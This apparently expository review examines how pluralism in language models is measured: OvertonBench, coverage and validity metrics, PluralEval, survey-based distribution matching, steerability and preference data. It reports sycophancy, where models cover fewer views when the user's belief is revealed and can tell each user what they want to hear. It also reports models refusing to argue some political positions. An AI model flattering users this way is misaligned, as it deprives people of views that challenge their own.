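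Repeating a survey of 1,208 people for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings. They gave it each participant's written view and ratings of other models' answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 points from averaging the participant's other seven ratings, a method that ignores the content of the answers.

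The paper's headline figure, a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated OvertonScores on the 15 political questions, is misleading. A high correlation was almost guaranteed because the researchers replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time with predictions before recalculating all the scores. In each comparison, seven of the eight models still had their human ratings.

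The paper also prints each model's predicted score next to its human score. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, the squared differences add up to 62, and the rank correlation across all eight models is

$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 62}{8\times 63}\approx 0.26$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is seventh in the human ranking and first in the automated one. Some reshuffling is expected because the human scores are close together, but a developer who used the automated test to choose between two similar models could easily pick the wrong one. The researchers recommend the automated test for narrowing down candidates before a human study, but it may be too unreliable even for that.

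### Pluralism and political neutrality

An answer can seem politically neutral because it is vague. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared OvertonScores with ratings from Model Slant, an earlier study in which people judged how far models' answers leaned towards Democrats or Republicans. Models that seemed more neutral tended to represent fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. For instance, o4-mini had the second-strongest slant in the earlier study and by far the highest OvertonScore on the shared questions.

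With only seven models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data can't establish a trade-off. Whatever the correlation, a test of neutrality wouldn't penalize a bland centrist answer that offends nobody but omits most of what people believe.

### Coverage without validity

OvertonBench gives credit for the views an answer includes but doesn't penalize it for adding views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a test of Overton pluralism needs a second number. If $O_H$ is the set of views that people support and $O_M$ is the set in the model's answer,

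$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|},\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Suppose people hold five views on a question. A model's answer contains four views, three of which are among those five. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.60, and its validity is 3/4, or 0.75. If the model adds two more views that nobody holds, coverage stays at 0.60, but validity falls to 0.50.

Both numbers depend on deciding when two views match. A vague sentence about balancing safety and freedom could match three different positions on gun control and make coverage look high. To avoid this, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) pairs a view in the answer with a reference view only if each is the other's best match, then removes both so that neither can count twice.

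The researchers also used coverage as a training reward. This raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score on a test of whether answers contain the reference views from 16.6 to 46.7. Asking the model for several perspectives without this training raised the score only to 27.2. The reward also encourages views that differ from one another, but it does not measure validity, so it does not penalize an invented view that is distinct.

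### PluralEval and comments from Reddit

PluralEval measures both coverage and validity without asking participants whether they feel represented. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) start from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes. Their software splits the comments into single opinions and groups those that make the same point. A judge model then checks which groups appear in a model's answer.

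The main finding about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, is that answers covered fewer of the views in the thread when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Such prompts also made models worse at judging how popular an opinion was. In one check, GPT-4.1 identified the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time under a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a belief.

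Peer reviewers objected that nobody had shown that higher scores match what people perceive as pluralism. Mundada and colleagues replied that people would first need to know all the views in a thread, which is hard to arrange. On 100 pairs of answers and opinions, the judge agreed with human annotators 80% of the time. Most of its mistakes were lenient: it accepted opinions that were on the same topic as the answer but subtly different from what the answer said. The researchers consider this harmless for comparisons because it affects every model. But it may not affect every model equally, since a lenient judge can accept more opinions when a long answer touches on many topics.

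### Who decides which views are reasonable

Each of these tests relies on a list of views from a different source, so the same answer could cover most of one list and little of another. OvertonBench uses the votes of people in the United States. PluralEval uses Reddit, whose users, one reviewer pointed out, are disproportionately male. Fu and colleagues adapted a dataset of machine-written perspectives that people later reviewed.

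Sorensen and colleagues define a reasonable answer as one supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or one that significant swaths of the population would agree with. Under the second criterion, a popular misconception could qualify. To avoid false balance, in which an answer presents a weak position as equal to a strong one, they suggest stating how much support each view has. They also allow for additional restrictions, for example on safety grounds. In practice, the developer whose model is being tested may set those restrictions.

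The definition also leaves open how many people make up a significant swath. A threshold of 10% would exclude the mixed position on gun control, which 5% of participants held. With no threshold, every participant with unusual votes adds a view that models must cover. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) also raises the question of whom a view is reasonable for, and objects that listing views separates them from the social positions that produce them. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built from arguments, also describes choosing valid perspectives as an unsolved problem.

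Separate lists for different countries or groups would make the choice more visible. None of the four studies that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria tested Overton pluralism this way; they all treated the population as a whole.

Publishing the omitted views would also help. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that existing Overton tests measure how much a model covers but not which topics it leaves out. Two models might both have a coverage of 0.6, even though one omits a fringe proposal and the other omits the main objection.

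### Comparing models with surveys

Tests of distributional pluralism usually borrow their list from an opinion survey. Researchers put a survey question to the model with the same options and compare its answers with the public's. One measure is the total variation distance,

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y\lvert P(y)-Q(y)\rvert$$

which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

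A small distance can hide important errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one in ten people chose. Errors about different groups can also cancel out. If 80% of one group and 20% of another equally large group favour a policy, overall support is 50%. A model that swaps these figures gets the overall figure right but is wrong by 60 points about each group.

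*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model's answers can also match the overall distribution of opinion in a population while telling each user what they want to hear. Suppose half of users support a car ban and half oppose it, and the model agrees with whoever is asking. Its answers would split evenly, as public opinion does, but no user would read an argument against their own position.

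Free text makes the comparison much harder. An essay may discuss all the options without choosing one, and for many open-ended requests there is no record of how often people give each answer. Turning the request into a multiple-choice question would make the answers easy to count, but a model that picks an option half the time may not defend it in half its essays. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* proposes estimating the space that a sample of human responses occupies, with no preset groups or opinions, and then checking which parts of that space the models' answers reach. A geometric measure like this could confuse differences in length and style with differences in opinion, as embedding similarity does.

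### Whether steering reaches the intended view

To test whether a model is steerable, Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether an instruction to represent a group brings the model's answers closer to the group's own. Suppose 60% of a group supports car-free streets. A model supports them in 50% of its answers without instructions, and in 95% when told to answer as a member of the group. The instruction had a large effect, but the distance from the group's real opinion grew from 0.10 to 0.35 because the model exaggerated a modest tendency into a stereotype.

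*POW* (2025) mapped the political positions that language models would argue for. Most models refused or failed to argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. The range of positions widened from Llama 2 to Llama 4, so language models don't inevitably have a narrow range.

### Preference data that leaves out views

The data that developers use to train reward models can narrow the range of viewpoints in a model's answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, contrasts the variation in people's preferences with that in models' answers. It argues that models can't learn some of people's preferences from data collected in the usual way.

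Annotators choose between answers that models wrote. If all four candidate answers favour more car-free streets, someone who wants to keep the cars can only pick the wording they dislike least, and the dataset will record a preference for car-free streets from a person who opposes them. Recruiting more varied annotators wouldn't fix this, because their opinions still wouldn't be among the choices. The study treats the ability to represent different preferences as an important intermediate step, though it doesn't recommend steering models towards every preference.

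### When full coverage makes models alike

Coverage within an answer and diversity between answers can conflict. Take the three positions on car-free streets again, with support of 50%, 30% and 20%, and suppose that a user asks three model families once each:

| How the families answer | Coverage of one answer | Chance that two families give the same answer | Average coverage of the three answers together |
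|---|---|---|---|
| All give a full survey of the three views | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Each picks one view at random, in proportion to public support | 0.33 | 38% | 0.67 |
| Each always gives a different view | 0.33 | 0% | 1.00 |
| All always give the most popular view | 0.33 | 100% | 0.33 |

A test of similarity between models gives the same result for the first and last rows, even though the first is best for a user who asks only one model and the last is worst. An Overton test easily distinguishes these two rows, but it gives a single answer the same score in the other three rows, so it can't detect whether the families differ.

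Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that answers look less diverse after post-training partly because each one combines information from several of the base model's answers. They found that aligned models' answers were also longer and left out irrelevant and unhelpful content. So on contested questions, high similarity between assistants could partly be a sign of good coverage.

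This explanation is limited because current models seem far from giving full surveys, judging by OvertonBench's scores, and few of the Infinity-Chat prompts concern contested views. It also doesn't fit requests for one slogan or metaphor, where the user wants a single idea rather than a survey of the possibilities. Even a full survey has a drawback if every model family writes the same one, because millions of readers would get the same framing and examples for each side.

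For contested questions, a more useful test of similarity between model families would compare which views they omit. If two families each cover 60% of the views and omit the same 40%, consulting both adds no views, but if their omissions differ, the two answers together could cover all of them.
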